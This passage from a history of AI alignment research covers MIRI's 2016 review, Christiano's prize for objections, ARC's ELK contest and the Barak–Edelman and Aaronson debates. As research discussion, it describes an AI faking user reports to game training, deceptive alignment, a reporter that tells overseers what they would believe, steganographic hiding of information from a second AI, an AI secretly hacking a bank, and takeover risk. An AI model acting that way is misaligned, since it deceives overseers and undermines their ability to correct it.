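The reviewer who found the flaw also asked why the paper had not used the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average. This method averages the experts' predictions but gives exponentially less weight to experts with larger total losses. Several earlier papers had used such methods with delays, and some allowed the delays to grow without limit, as long as they grew more slowly than the time elapsed.

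Soares replied that the coin example was designed to defeat this method. After a long run of heads, nearly all the weight moves to the gambler who always says heads, so the forecaster is almost certain that the next coin will land heads when the chance is actually fifty-fifty. The delays in the example grow in proportion to the time elapsed, so the earlier guarantees do not apply. One could give later predictions less weight, but somebody could then make the runs grow even faster.

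That is a good answer if the example is sound, but the other external reviewer was not convinced that it was. The dispute is about how to define regret, which is how much worse a forecaster does than the best expert on the list. The honest expert loses half as much as a gambler on average, so it has no average regret when compared with any single gambler. But if the list has one gambler who always says heads and another who always says tails, whichever of them guessed the latest coin correctly is ahead of the honest expert. If regret is measured against the luckiest expert in hindsight, it stays high forever, even on average. Both sides can be right, depending on whether one averages the losses before or after choosing the best expert.

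Soares did not address this point. He wrote that he agreed with nearly all of the other reviewer's report, which also said that the paper added "very little to what is already known". That reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The reviewer who found the flaw in Lemma 7 estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and another month or two to write a correct proof.

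### The theorem-prover paper

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did much better. They worked in HOL, a logic used by several programs that check mathematical proofs. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, they built a copy of HOL inside HOL and connected the two with extra assumptions about very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals. For a given sentence, their software automatically proves that if the inner copy can prove the sentence by assuming that *n* of these sets exist, then the sentence is true, provided that *n* + 1 exist.

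A program that assumed ten such sets could use this to check and trust an update that assumed nine, and so on down. The programmer can make the chain as long as they like, but it must end.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any depth in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed and said the follow-up work was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

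One of the advisers called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected future AI to reason mostly by heuristics and use logic only occasionally. The adviser also saw easier ways around Gödel's theorem for any agent that did rely on proofs. Its designers could add enough axioms for a large but finite number of successors, or let the agent rewrite only certain parts of itself.

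Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it didn't help. A finite chain would work, he said, but nobody at MIRI planned to run such agents. He saw their trouble with self-reference as a symptom of a missing theory of good reasoning, which a workaround would not supply. He also argued that heuristics would not solve the problem, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either.

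The adviser and Soares were no longer arguing about the paper, but about whether the problems of idealised reasoners carry over to real ones.

### Two papers meant as one result

"Inductive Coherence" defines a condition on a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds proofs. The probabilities must converge, and they must respect logical relations along the way. For instance, if at most one of several sentences can be true, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1, even before the program knows which one is true. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the condition.

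One external reviewer did not see why these were the right properties to want. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Anyone who had to act soon would need to use an early estimate, and the reviewer suspected that no algorithm could determine how far such an estimate was from its final value. The other external reviewer asked for natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

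Soares admitted that the paper should have included examples, and supplied one. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. If a method treats each axiom as a separate guess with probability one half, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than one in a thousand, and the chance that the whole infinite list is true is zero. The method therefore cannot work out what is likely if arithmetic is true. An inductively coherent program avoids this problem.

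Speed troubled him less. He counted even an absurdly slow algorithm as progress, because the best-known ideal of learning, Solomonoff induction, cannot run on any computer. The reviewer who found the flaw in Lemma 7 criticised the paper on delayed results more sharply on this point. To that reviewer, it seemed "self-defeating" to address a problem that arises from limited computing power with a method that assumes unlimited power.

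Soares's main defence was that the reviewers had seen only half of the result. Inductive coherence deals with logical relations between sentences, while the paper on delayed results deals with patterns, such as noticing that 5 and 3 appear equally often in the digits of π computed so far and expecting the same of later digits. Each problem had simple methods, but the methods for one did not seem to work with those for the other, and MIRI found this conflict much more interesting than either algorithm. Before the reviews began, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he counted the two papers as one entry in MIRI's top five. Open Philanthropy counted them as two, and different reviewers read them.

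The complaint is fair but limited. If the two papers had counted as one, a paper solving the "grain of truth" problem in game theory would have made the list. The problem is whether players can learn about one another while always giving some probability to the strategies the others really use. Soares gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a "good" review, higher than any paper in the table. But MIRI could have explained the connection between the two papers in the papers themselves. An adviser who had read MIRI's blog noticed the conflict between the two methods and called it "perhaps more interesting" than inductive coherence alone, but was still not very optimistic.

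### Would it make AI safer?

The advisers generally did not think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That case matters most today because deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems.

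The adviser who reviewed inductive coherence pointed out that a system can miss patterns and still be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. An inductively coherent system, however, could assign full confidence to a false claim and act on it, and would still count as coherent if it would have corrected the mistake with more time. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way to train AI by trial and error, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers had found this bias, designed a correction and shown that it helped in modern systems.

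Soares also thought this was good research, but expected other people to do it without MIRI's help. He traced the disagreement to two deeper questions. The first was how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and Soares thought it would be very hard. The second was whether basic research could change what kind of AI people built first, and he was more hopeful about this than the advisers were. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking a proof. Soares said that MIRI chose its problems partly by mathematical intuition, which he found "really difficult" to pass on.

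The advisers' views differed. Christiano, who had thought about these issues the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The adviser who reviewed the paper on delayed results saw little value in it but thought somebody should be exploring MIRI's general approach. That adviser mainly worried that MIRI wanted to find exactly the right mathematical model of the world, and thought it wiser to expect mistakes in the model and design systems that could tolerate them.

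The external reviewers and the advisers found the progress in the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the theorem-prover paper. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

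### Half a million dollars, then nearly four

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It said it could have justified any figure from nothing to the larger amount. It made the grant partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review. A renewal after two years would probably require a stronger and more easily assessed case for the research, or impressive work of a different kind.

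Open Philanthropy had promised to publish more of its reasoning. In July 2017 Dewey wrote an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which he described as a search for a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. He doubted that such an account would apply to the AI people were likely to build, and thought it more promising to train AI systems to learn good reasoning from humans. He was also skeptical because MIRI had persuaded so few AI researchers, even among thoughtful ones he would have expected to be sympathetic.

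By then MIRI had published its missing result, logical induction, which is the computable reasoner mentioned in the previous section. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, it circulated a draft in August 2016 and released the full paper on September 12.

A logical inductor works like a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. The main requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit prices that failed to reflect a pattern in the digits of π, or prices that broke the rules of logic, for example by adding up to more than a dollar for sentences that cannot be true together. This one requirement covers what the two earlier papers had treated separately, which supports Soares's claim that they belonged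 together.

In the autumn of 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It credited this change from the previous year largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding by both the field at large and at least one of the funder's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The grant paid $1.25 million a year, close to what Open Philanthropy had declined to give the year before, but required MIRI to raise an equal amount elsewhere, as MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains.

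One enthusiastic reader is weak evidence, especially when a funder has been looking for one, and Open Philanthropy drew a cautious conclusion. It was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI had "a nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in the field and worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

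### What became of the agenda

The reviews led to a corrected proof and a smaller grant, but there is little sign that they changed what MIRI worked on. In May 2016, before replying to the reviews, MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning. In July it renamed its older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from the new one. The theorists then continued much as before. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated their programme as "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and MIRI was still revising the resulting paper in 2020.

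MIRI itself later became less confident, for other reasons. In 2018 it began keeping much of its newer research private, and in 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. In 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left, though some of the researchers have continued elsewhere.

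## Prizes for criticism and for solutions, 2018–2022

In March 2018 Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, published *Prize for probable problems*, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI safety was "doomed". Almost four years later, at ARC, he helped run a much larger contest in which outsiders proposed solutions and ARC's researchers looked for flaws in them.

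### Paying for objections

Christiano's approach, iterated amplification, tries to extend a person's judgement to AI systems more capable than that person. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works* illustrates it with a person called Hugh. Hugh first rates actions himself, and developers train a model on his ratings. He then gets several copies of that model as assistants. He can split a hard question into parts, give the parts to the copies and use their answers to make better ratings. Developers train a second model on these ratings, give Hugh copies of it, and repeat the process. Christiano hoped each round would preserve "corrigibility", roughly a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control.

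Entrants had until April 20 to post a link to an argument, which could be one they had already published. Christiano would choose up to three favourites and made no promise that his decisions would be defensible. He said the contest was unfair because he had never set out his ideas clearly, and that he would not treat a lack of fatal objections as evidence in his favour. He already knew of many possible problems and listed six. He wanted an argument that some problem would defeat every natural attempt to fix it.

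One reader asked whether that meant a mathematical proof. Christiano doubted that a proof would convince anyone by itself, because there are so many ways to formalise the problem. He linked to a few arguments that had changed his mind before and noted that none of them used advanced mathematics.

He was more exact about the extra computing that safety required, which he wanted to become a negligible share of the total as AI systems grew more complex. An argument that a safe system would always need ten times as much computing as an unsafe one would have qualified for the prize. If the extra computing grew faster than the computing the unsafe system needed, he would consider the approach doomed. None of the winners criticised the approach on this ground.

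### Three objections to small pieces

All three winning entries concerned Christiano's proposal, as part of the plan, that each worker should see only a tiny piece of any task. He had proposed this because a cleverly written text might manipulate Hugh or one of his assistants, and the damage could then spread through the system.

William Saunders, posting as William_S, won $2,000 for explaining how small a worker's inputs would have to be. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* he reported Christiano's guess that a worker would probably be safe if it could only ever receive 10⁸ different inputs, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these limits correspond to phrases of about two words and about seven. Developers could replace a worker this restricted with a table listing its response to every input. Saunders had mostly been imagining a person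 who reads whole documents and uses common sense, and he became more nervous about the approach when he realised that Christiano's optimism was about the restricted version.

The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares the problem to translation. A good translator uses knowledge that they cannot put into words and can apply only when they see a whole sentence, so people who each translate two words cannot use it. Dai argued that being helpful and leaving the user in control also depend on this kind of knowledge, so workers who saw only fragments would take requests too literally. The system might learn what it lacked from people outside it, but there too, large pieces could corrupt those people and small ones would leave out what it needed to learn.

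Christiano answered that Dai was counting some ordinary mistakes as failures of corrigibility. Dai's example was an AI that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks a bank without realising that its user would object. Christiano called this incompetence, which he thought developers could probably avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack to stop the user from correcting it. He accepted that Dai's concerns mattered for whether the system would be competent enough.

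The exchange also showed how hard the ideas were to follow. Christiano had warned against an AI that first estimates the user's values and then does whatever is best according to the estimate. Dai had misunderstood the warning because he assumed that the estimate would include the AI's uncertainty. Saunders had been confused too, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers were.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection based on Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given a suitable input. Langlois argued that a large network of workers could be Turing complete even if each worker saw very little, and that any version able to answer general questions probably would be. An attacker might then find an input that makes the whole system run the attacker's program. Hackers already attack ordinary software in a similar way, by combining fragments of a program's own code.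 Saunders added that dividing the work into small pieces could make such an attack harder to detect, because no worker would see enough of it. Langlois did not prove that a useful system must have this weakness, and Christiano described the argument as an intuition pump.

Another commenter, who did not win, worried about errors that accumulate. Suppose round *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a safety failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of getting through *n* rounds safely is

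(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

With a 1% risk of failure in each round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a failure is about 37%. Christiano thought the commenter had misdescribed how the system would handle hard questions, but agreed that developers would need a guarantee covering questions they could not yet generate. He was optimistic that they could train a model to avoid the worst mistakes, though he conceded that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

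Christiano said that the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where to explain himself better. He did not abandon the approach.

### A diamond and two reporters

By the end of 2021 Christiano had founded ARC and come to believe that the most serious problems would remain even if amplification worked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a story about a diamond to explain one of these problems in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

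An AI system guards a diamond in a vault fitted with a camera, traps and other devices. For each of the many plans it considers, a part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the camera would show. The owner judges which forecasts look good, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast does. But some plans are too complicated for the owner to understand. Under one of them, a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would show the diamond on its pedestal, so the owner would approve the plan.

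To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. In this sense it knows that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report facts like this. Christiano and colleagues imagined adding a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

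Developers can train the reporter only on cases in which people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One, the direct translator, converts the information in the predictor into human terms. If the thief has fooled the camera, it reports that the diamond is gone. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so in the same case it reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

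Asking the AI whether it is honest does not help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that answers "Yes" because it outputs whatever its questioner is most likely to believe.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues turned his habit of looking for stories of failure into a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the training might produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the honest reporter. If this reply succeeds, the breaker must find another case. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

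An improbable failure still counts, but the model must understand the question and knowingly give a clearly wrong answer. The players can leave details vague, as mathematicians do in an informal proof, as long as they could fill them in if challenged.

Christiano and colleagues usually tested methods on a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one affects the probabilities of others. Whether a thief is in the room, for instance, affects what the camera shows. The human has a different Bayes net. They knew that real AI systems would be messier, but expected a method that failed in this simple case to fail in harder ones.

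In the game, the builder first suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. The breaker answers that the reporter could simulate an unusually thorough human, who checks for every trick a person might think of but would still miss tricks that only the AI understands.

The builder then uses amplification, giving people AI assistants to improve their knowledge. The breaker may accept that the assistants are honest and work well, but object that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictor's weights to improve its forecasts, might produce knowledge with less computation than any research that people could follow. With a similar amount of computation, the predictor would then know things that the assisted humans did not, and the reporter could simulate those humans.

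This problem resembles one on Christiano's 2018 list, which was that people might be unable to oversee an AI properly "even if amplification works quite well". The winners of the 2018 prize had mainly questioned whether amplification would work. Christiano's research therefore moved towards a problem he had already suspected, and there is little sign that the winning objections changed its direction.

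The game favours the breaker because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work as AI systems became much more capable than people. They also expected that focusing on the worst case would speed up research, since one person can reject an idea in an afternoon without running an experiment. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or understand why the problem was hard.

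### A $20,000 idea and its counterexample

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample that ARC had published. ARC would pay up to $50,000 for a new idea that looked promising enough or that took another new idea to defeat. It also offered smaller sums for novel counterexamples and for clarifying the problem.

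Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest sum in the first round, for a proposal that starts with a series of robberies. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a thief who covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames of the video, so a person watching would miss it, though they would notice the first nine.

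The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is missing after the ninth and safe after the tenth. Marks proposed penalising a reporter for sudden changes like this.

To do so, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious choice is the predictor's internal state, a long list of numbers *z*. If *R*(*z*) is the reporter's answer to a question such as how far the diamond is from its pedestal, they could penalise large values of

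|*R*(*z*) − *R*(*z*′)| / ‖*z* − *z*′‖

for pairs of similar states *z* and *z*′. Suppose the thief carries the diamond a kilometre away each time. The direct translator's answer stays near 1,000 metres, while the human simulator's drops from 1,000 to zero although the state has barely changed.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so their representations may be very close. An honest reporter must give opposite answers to them, so it incurs a large penalty. A human simulator may be able to change its answers more smoothly, in which case the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

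A builder might respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring that small changes in its internal state lead to small changes in what happens next. But small changes in the world can have large effects. A ball that barely gets over a hill ends up far from one that started slightly slower and rolled back. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems, though it did not prove that none exists.

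### How strong the refutations were

ARC sorted the winners by strategy, and 16 of the 29 entries in its list proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A true account of the world should help with this, but a human simulator's answers might not.

The simplest counterexample is steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. The reporter could answer as a human would while using its choice of words to pass extra information to the second AI. Some entrants tried to block this by allowing only a few fixed answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide information in details that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. It acknowledged that such a code might be too hard to compute in realistic cases. It awarded these entries prizes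 because defeating them required the extra, pessimistic assumption that the code could be computed.

ARC took another counterexample from cryptography. Some entrants, who received honourable mentions, had proposed detecting a human simulator by testing whether developers could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour in other ways. ARC answered that training might produce an obfuscated simulator that gave the same answers but that nobody could adapt. It cited indistinguishability obfuscation as an extreme case and thought much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals.

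These refutations are weaker than the 2021 attack on circular security. Hopkins, Jain and Lin had fixed rules and could prove how often their attacker would win. ARC only had to describe a world in which a proposal might fail, and its own researchers decided whether the description was good enough. Another winning idea was for developers to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could not tell what a human would believe. ARC was not sure that its counterexample to this idea was computationally possible. A proposal could therefore have a counterexample and still work in practice.

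### Who built, and what it cost them

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The main prizes averaged just under $8,000, and nobody received $50,000. ARC admitted that its standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest and that it had no time to correct mistakes.

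ARC published the winners' names but not their professions, so its results do not show how many were mathematicians. Marks was then a graduate student in mathematics at Harvard and later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, had a doctorate in mathematics and was working at OpenAI; he later joined ARC. Other winners were already well known in alignment research, including Ramana Kumar, co-author of the theorem-prover paper that had impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer, and Abram Demski, a theorist at MIRI. The list includes no leading complexity theorist or cryptographer.

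Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy and sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC could hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky warned that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, but had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety, including with Christiano. By his own rough account, after 10 to 15 hours of reading, thinking and getting feedback from ARC, he understood why the problem was hard and doubted that he would produce a winning entry. After another 10 to 15 hours, he had proposals that ARC would have awarded $15,000 if he had not been on its board. He did not regard them as real progress on alignment, but he thought he had learned enough to "nitpick" the ELK report, which was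 what he had wanted.

Other estimates were similar. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, thought that someone like her starting from the finished text would need about 20 hours to produce an entry with an even chance of winning $5,000. An ARC employee considered newcomers with a technical degree promising if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours: ten studying the report, ten clearing up confusions and ten working on the proposal. The same employee expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour.

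If the average proposal took 20 hours, the 197 entries represent almost 4,000 hours of work, or about two years for one full-time researcher. ARC also had to read them all. The AI Alignment Prize, a separate contest for alignment research in general, had attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. Its organisers blamed its difficulties on a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time. ARC offered more money and a narrower task, with worked examples and a promise to answer "dumb questions".

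### What builders could not criticise

The narrower task also limited what an outsider could challenge. In 2018 critics could attack any part of iterated amplification, including its aims. In 2022 outsiders mostly proposed solutions and ARC mostly looked for flaws in them, so the contest subjected the entrants' ideas to much more criticism than ARC's. An entrant could submit a new counterexample, or argue that two of ARC's pessimistic assumptions contradicted each other. But someone who thought that the worst case was the wrong standard, or that real predictors would never resemble ARC's test cases, had no obvious way to win with that argument. ARC itself wrote that the failures in those cases "may or may not come up in practice".

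ARC said that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and the number and quality of the submissions surprised it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how often different people would arrive at the same one. ARC had a counterexample to each of the winning strategies, so it did not adopt any of them as a solution.

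ARC's next approach to ELK came from its own research. ARC published a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to connect them. Formalising this presumption became central to ARC's work on ELK and led to its programme on heuristic arguments. In 2026, ARC held another public contest and asked entrants to estimate what neural networks do.

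## Public criticism from Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson

In November 2022, after ARC's contest had ended, two complexity theorists published broader criticisms of alignment research within days of each other, on blogs where anyone could reply. Boaz Barak of Harvard, who also works in cryptography and had defended its proofs against Koblitz in 2007, wrote with Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there. Scott Aaronson, a quantum complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was about halfway through a year at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted the relevance of MIRI's papers in 2016, while these essays questioned the assumptions about future AI behind much of the field.

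### Six claims about goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman examined the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and destroy much or all of humanity. They accepted that AI would one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but had doubts about its goals. They defined a system as having a goal if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. They counted designing a bridge as a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over a decade counted as long-term, because nobody can be confident in the strategy until the company has carried it out.

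The scenario requires a powerful AI with long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argued that it also requires a stronger condition, that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains. Otherwise people could defend themselves with equally powerful AIs that have short-term goals. Barak and Edelman imagined a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and made six claims to cast doubt on the idea that the all-AI firm would dominate.

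1. Extra intelligence helps less as the horizon grows. Elaborate weather models beat simple averages over days but not over long periods. In Swedish army tests, chief executives of large firms scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. This is an empirical claim.
2. Developers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system. This was a forecast about engineering, based on early studies of what neural networks represent internally.
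3. There may be "scaling laws" that limit what an AI can achieve with given data and hardware, so it could not improve itself forever by rewriting its own code. This is also empirical.
4. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, gets much harder when the reward comes late. If each action has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of avoiding one for *H* actions is (1 − *q*)^*H*. With *q* = 0.1 and 50 actions, that is about one in 200. The formula is mathematics, but whether real tasks resemble it is an empirical question.
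5. There will therefore be powerful AIs whose developers trained them on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. This is a forecast. Barak and Edelman also expected training to supply far more experience than any job could, about 500,000 years of a typical worker's reading on their figures. (They wrote five million.)
6. Short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is connected to the training objective. This claim is mostly conceptual.

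They illustrated the last claim with GPT-3. A model optimising its total score over a long text could repeat the word "blah". The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 does not do this because it was trained to predict each word of human-written text, not to make its own later words predictable.

Barak and Edelman said these claims were more likely true than false, but not proven. When they posted the essay on LessWrong, they described it as something between a collaboration and an adversarial collaboration, with views closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. They wanted researchers to put more effort into AIs restricted to short horizons, which could harden computer systems against attack and monitor other AIs.

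### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, by then running ARC, wrote the most detailed reply. He agreed with much of the essay, including its scepticism of stories in which an AI outwits everyone with an incomprehensible plan. But he put the risk of an AI takeover at 10–20% and considered it the largest single threat to humanity's survival.

Christiano objected mainly that Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason why powerful AIs might all have long-term goals, namely that people would want AIs that plan far ahead. He proposed two other reasons.

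In one scenario, a company trains an AI to write software and scores the code by what users report in the first hour. The AI can score well by writing good code or code that fakes the reports. Weeks later the company discovers the fakes and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI may learn to stop faking reports, or to avoid only the fakes that the company would eventually discover. In the second case, the AI's goal now depends on what happens weeks later, although the company only wanted it to do a short task. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

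Christiano's other route was deceptive alignment. An AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training has a reason to score well, because training would alter the goal if it scored badly. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, so researchers cannot tell from good scores which goal the AI has. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

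Edelman, posting as benedelman, thought companies would notice tampering because, like a dishonest employee, it would cost them money. Another reader compared the problem to climate change, where most of the harm falls on other people, and Edelman granted that the comparison would be convincing if the harm from AI also fell mostly on others. Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt companies, but he worried because he thought they could make the immediate trouble go away with more training of the same kind.

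Edelman found deceptive alignment speculative but plausible. He argued that it would support the loss-of-control scenario only if it happened "all the time", since otherwise people could use the powerful AIs that were not deceptive. His argument is a good reply to the claim that *only* long-term AIs will be powerful. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if deception were inconsistent, but pointed out that developers might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

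Barak answered by describing how a software company might divide its work among AIs. One AI would propose a feature and name the measure it should improve, such as website speed. Others would write the code, test it and evaluate the results, each with its own short-term objective. Christiano expected companies to try this, but compared it to laypeople supervising Amazon's senior engineers if those engineers cared only about looking good that day. He was fairly optimistic that such a system could work somewhat beyond human level, but thought nobody knew how far beyond.

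### What the exchange settled

Edelman partly conceded two of the six claims. He agreed that the data on chief executives might be the essay's weakest point, and that extracting short-term modules would probably be extremely hard. Barak called module extraction an open question and accepted that deterring hostile AIs was "very problematic", though he still hoped people could prevent attacks by making computer systems more secure.

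Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016, made a more mathematical objection to the claim about long horizons. In many chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow until the starting conditions no longer help predict the outcome, and the best forecast is a fixed long-run average. Kosoy argued that this requires a system confined to a limited range of states. Wealth and technology have kept growing, so they have no such average to return to. Barak replied that one can split the future into a trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as a complicated one, and chaotic noise that nobody can predict. This reply works for a forecaster who only observes, but an agent can also change what happens. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of pinball. No player can predict where the ball will be after several bounces, but a better player might hit it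 so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

Barak and Christiano could not establish how much they disagreed. Christiano would have accepted a 75% chance that AI built with current methods would avoid these problems. He thought 90% was too high but plausible, and 99% hard to defend. Barak disliked giving probabilities for such events and doubted that anyone could meaningfully distinguish 75% from 90%.

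Repairing Lemma 7 had been enough to settle whether MIRI's theorem held. When Edelman partly conceded the point about chief executives, this weakened the essay's conclusion without refuting it, because the conclusion had never been deduced from the six claims. But nobody could have raised Barak and Edelman's main question by checking a proof. They asked whether a dangerous AI would face unaided humans or humans with equally good tools. In response, the founder of a theoretical agenda gave a step-by-step account of how short-term training might go wrong, with rough probabilities.

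There is no sign that the exchange changed ARC's programme. Barak liked to think about time horizons partly because they might be easier to define than human values. Christiano answered that most alignment research does not need to define human values either, citing ELK, which concerns only whether an AI says things it knows to be false. He also defended working on situations that may never arise, as cryptographers sometimes do.

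### Aaronson's "Reform" branch

In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson took up the old jibe that AI alignment is a religion and divided the field into an "Orthodox" branch, typified by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a "Reform" branch, to which he belonged. He listed eight differences between them. Reformers worried at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as about AI with bad goals, and thought a slow disaster that people could see coming was more likely than a sudden one. They wanted to win over the public and mainstream science. They also doubted that a superintelligence could take over the world without a stable power supply, good connections to physical machinery and probably some human allies.

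The most important difference for theoretical research is about evidence. Aaronson thought that studying existing systems was one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas were promising. In slides also titled *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) said that a science usually needs data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". He wrote that alignment had had neither until very recently. That is harsh on MIRI, which had proved theorems, though no proof could show whether it had chosen the right problem.

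Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher who defended the Orthodox side in the comments, accepted half of the list as slightly biased but basically right and called the other half unfair. He said that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting months, not just hours or days, and that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them but found it too slow. Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at solving problems without feedback, and said this was why the Orthodox were so pessimistic. He asked how the failures of an image generator like DALL-E could show which methods would work on an AI that was trying to deceive its makers. Another reader later argued that nobody would get to experiment on superhuman agents more than once, so only a rigorous theory could help. *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a complaint that the labels would divide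 the field into tribes.

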